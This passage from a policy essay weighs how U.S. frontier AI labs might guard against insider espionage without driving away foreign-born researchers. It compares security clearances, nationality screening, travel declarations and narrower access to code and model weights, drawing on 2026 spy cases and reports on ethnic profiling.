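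*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the security of frontier labs is a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. This seems right when the threat is the most capable spies, because a lab would pay to defend against a foreign state while much of the benefit would go to the country.

But in the July agenda, experts ranked vetting tenth by cost-effectiveness and did not include it among their ten most important priorities. Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly restrictive vetting could slow research and make labs less attractive to top talent.

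Requiring formal clearances would hurt recruitment the most because, apart from rare exceptions, only American citizens can hold them. Reserving sensitive work for cleared staff would have kept out both Ding and Alfozan, but also a large share of the honest researchers at every American lab. An Indian engineer can wait more than a decade for permanent residence, then normally another five years before applying for citizenship. In April 2026, Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, called for a faster route to citizenship for such workers, whom she described as a "national strategic asset" (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026, *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*). That would make it easier to require clearances without losing recruits, but Congress would have to approve it, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in it.

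Delay is a problem even for citizens. In 2024 the fastest 90% of background investigations for top-secret clearance took about eight months on average. A lab could give new staff less sensitive work while they waited, as many defence contractors do, but a strong candidate may prefer an employer that lets them start the full job on the first day.

Clearances also tend to miss people who turn against their employer after being cleared. Ames held one throughout his nine years as a spy. Gekker and colleagues cite Ding's case as a sign that ordinary checks are not enough, but even a full government investigation in 2019 would have come before his first known contact with a recruiter. Only the repeated checks they recommend would have had a chance of catching him, perhaps by finding his second job or his company in China.

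Suspicion based on nationality could also return through the clearance process. Investigators ask about foreign relatives and contacts, which immigrants have more of, and someone has to decide which ones matter. In 1950 the American government withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, over alleged communist sympathies. Qian returned to China in 1955 and started its rocket programme. His case is unusual, but it shows that excluding a suspected researcher can do far more harm than keeping them.

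In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) look for a compromise in risk-based vetting that would let labs keep recruiting abroad. This approach is sensible if risk depends on the job and on specific facts, such as an undeclared payment from a foreign company, but it would amount to nationality screening if the main risk factor were an applicant's passport.

### Pressure after October and November 2026

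Dwoskin and colleagues report that Alfozan's arrest in October started a fierce debate about Silicon Valley's reliance on foreign staff. In *Congress Presses Ahead with Nvidia National Security Investigations*, Lindsay McKenzie (2026) reports that congressional committees planned to question Nvidia's executives about chip exports and possible security breaches.

KQED's *For Some Asian Americans in Tech, Nvidia Scandal Ignites Fears of Blame* (2026) reported that Asian Americans in the industry feared being blamed. Huang is an American citizen who has lived in the country since childhood, and the alleged spy approached him through a relationship. Screening foreign job applicants would not have prevented the approach.

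The wider threat from China is real. *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying* (Martin and Heijmans, 2026) describes a German case in which prosecutors accuse a married couple of cultivating professors in AI and other fields. Some of the professors travelled to China to give paid "civilian" lectures to state arms companies. The couple allegedly pursued experts already established in Germany, so the useful defence would have been to warn the professors, not to check foreigners.

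*Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (Castro, 2026) argues that Washington should respond to the Nvidia affair with targeted enforcement, because sweeping restrictions could help China's companies. The argument concerns chip exports, but it applies at least as well to people, who can take their skills to a competitor. Government help for companies also has limits. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some executives said military investigators' assistance was often one-sided.

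*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the National Security Agency is considering rules for using AI in cryptography, the study of codes. The rules could require security clearances and let the agency see the findings first. They aren't final, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work, which suggests that a clearance requirement could stop research at several labs at once, while mathematicians abroad could continue theirs.

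### Rules that apply to everyone

A lab can also limit what each employee can take, without first working out whom to distrust. Gekker and colleagues want this "need-to-know" principle to apply even to cleared staff. It would restrict an American who sells secrets for money as much as a foreign agent. The lab could also require a second person to approve any bulk copying of code or weights.

| Measure | Main cost | Spy hired under a real name | Employee recruited later |
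|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding some nationalities | Lost talent, and usually illegal | Stops only those with the excluded passports | Misses anyone of another nationality |
| Formal government clearance | Excludes nearly all non-citizens and takes months | May expose some | Helps only if repeated |
| Government checks without a clearance | Intrudes on privacy and may still favour citizens | May expose some | Helps only if repeated |
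| Declaring travel, outside work and foreign approaches | A little paperwork for everyone | Relies on honesty, though a lie can be evidence later | Helps if the employee reports the first approach |
| Narrower access | Slower research for everyone | Limits the theft | Limits the theft |

Restricting access slows research, but the slowdown affects everyone, and a lab can restore access when a project ends. It would take much longer to win back researchers who had come to believe that a lab, or the country, did not want them. Government checks still make sense for the few people who can copy a frontier model's weights, a group that should be small anyway.

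A rule that applies to everyone can still be unfair to one group if managers enforce it selectively. All scientists had to answer questions about foreign funding on federal grant forms, yet by Yang's count almost 90 per cent of the China Initiative's defendants were of Asian descent. A lab that requires all staff to declare foreign travel should therefore record whom it investigates for breaking the rule, and have someone outside the security team check whether nearly all of those people come from the same country.
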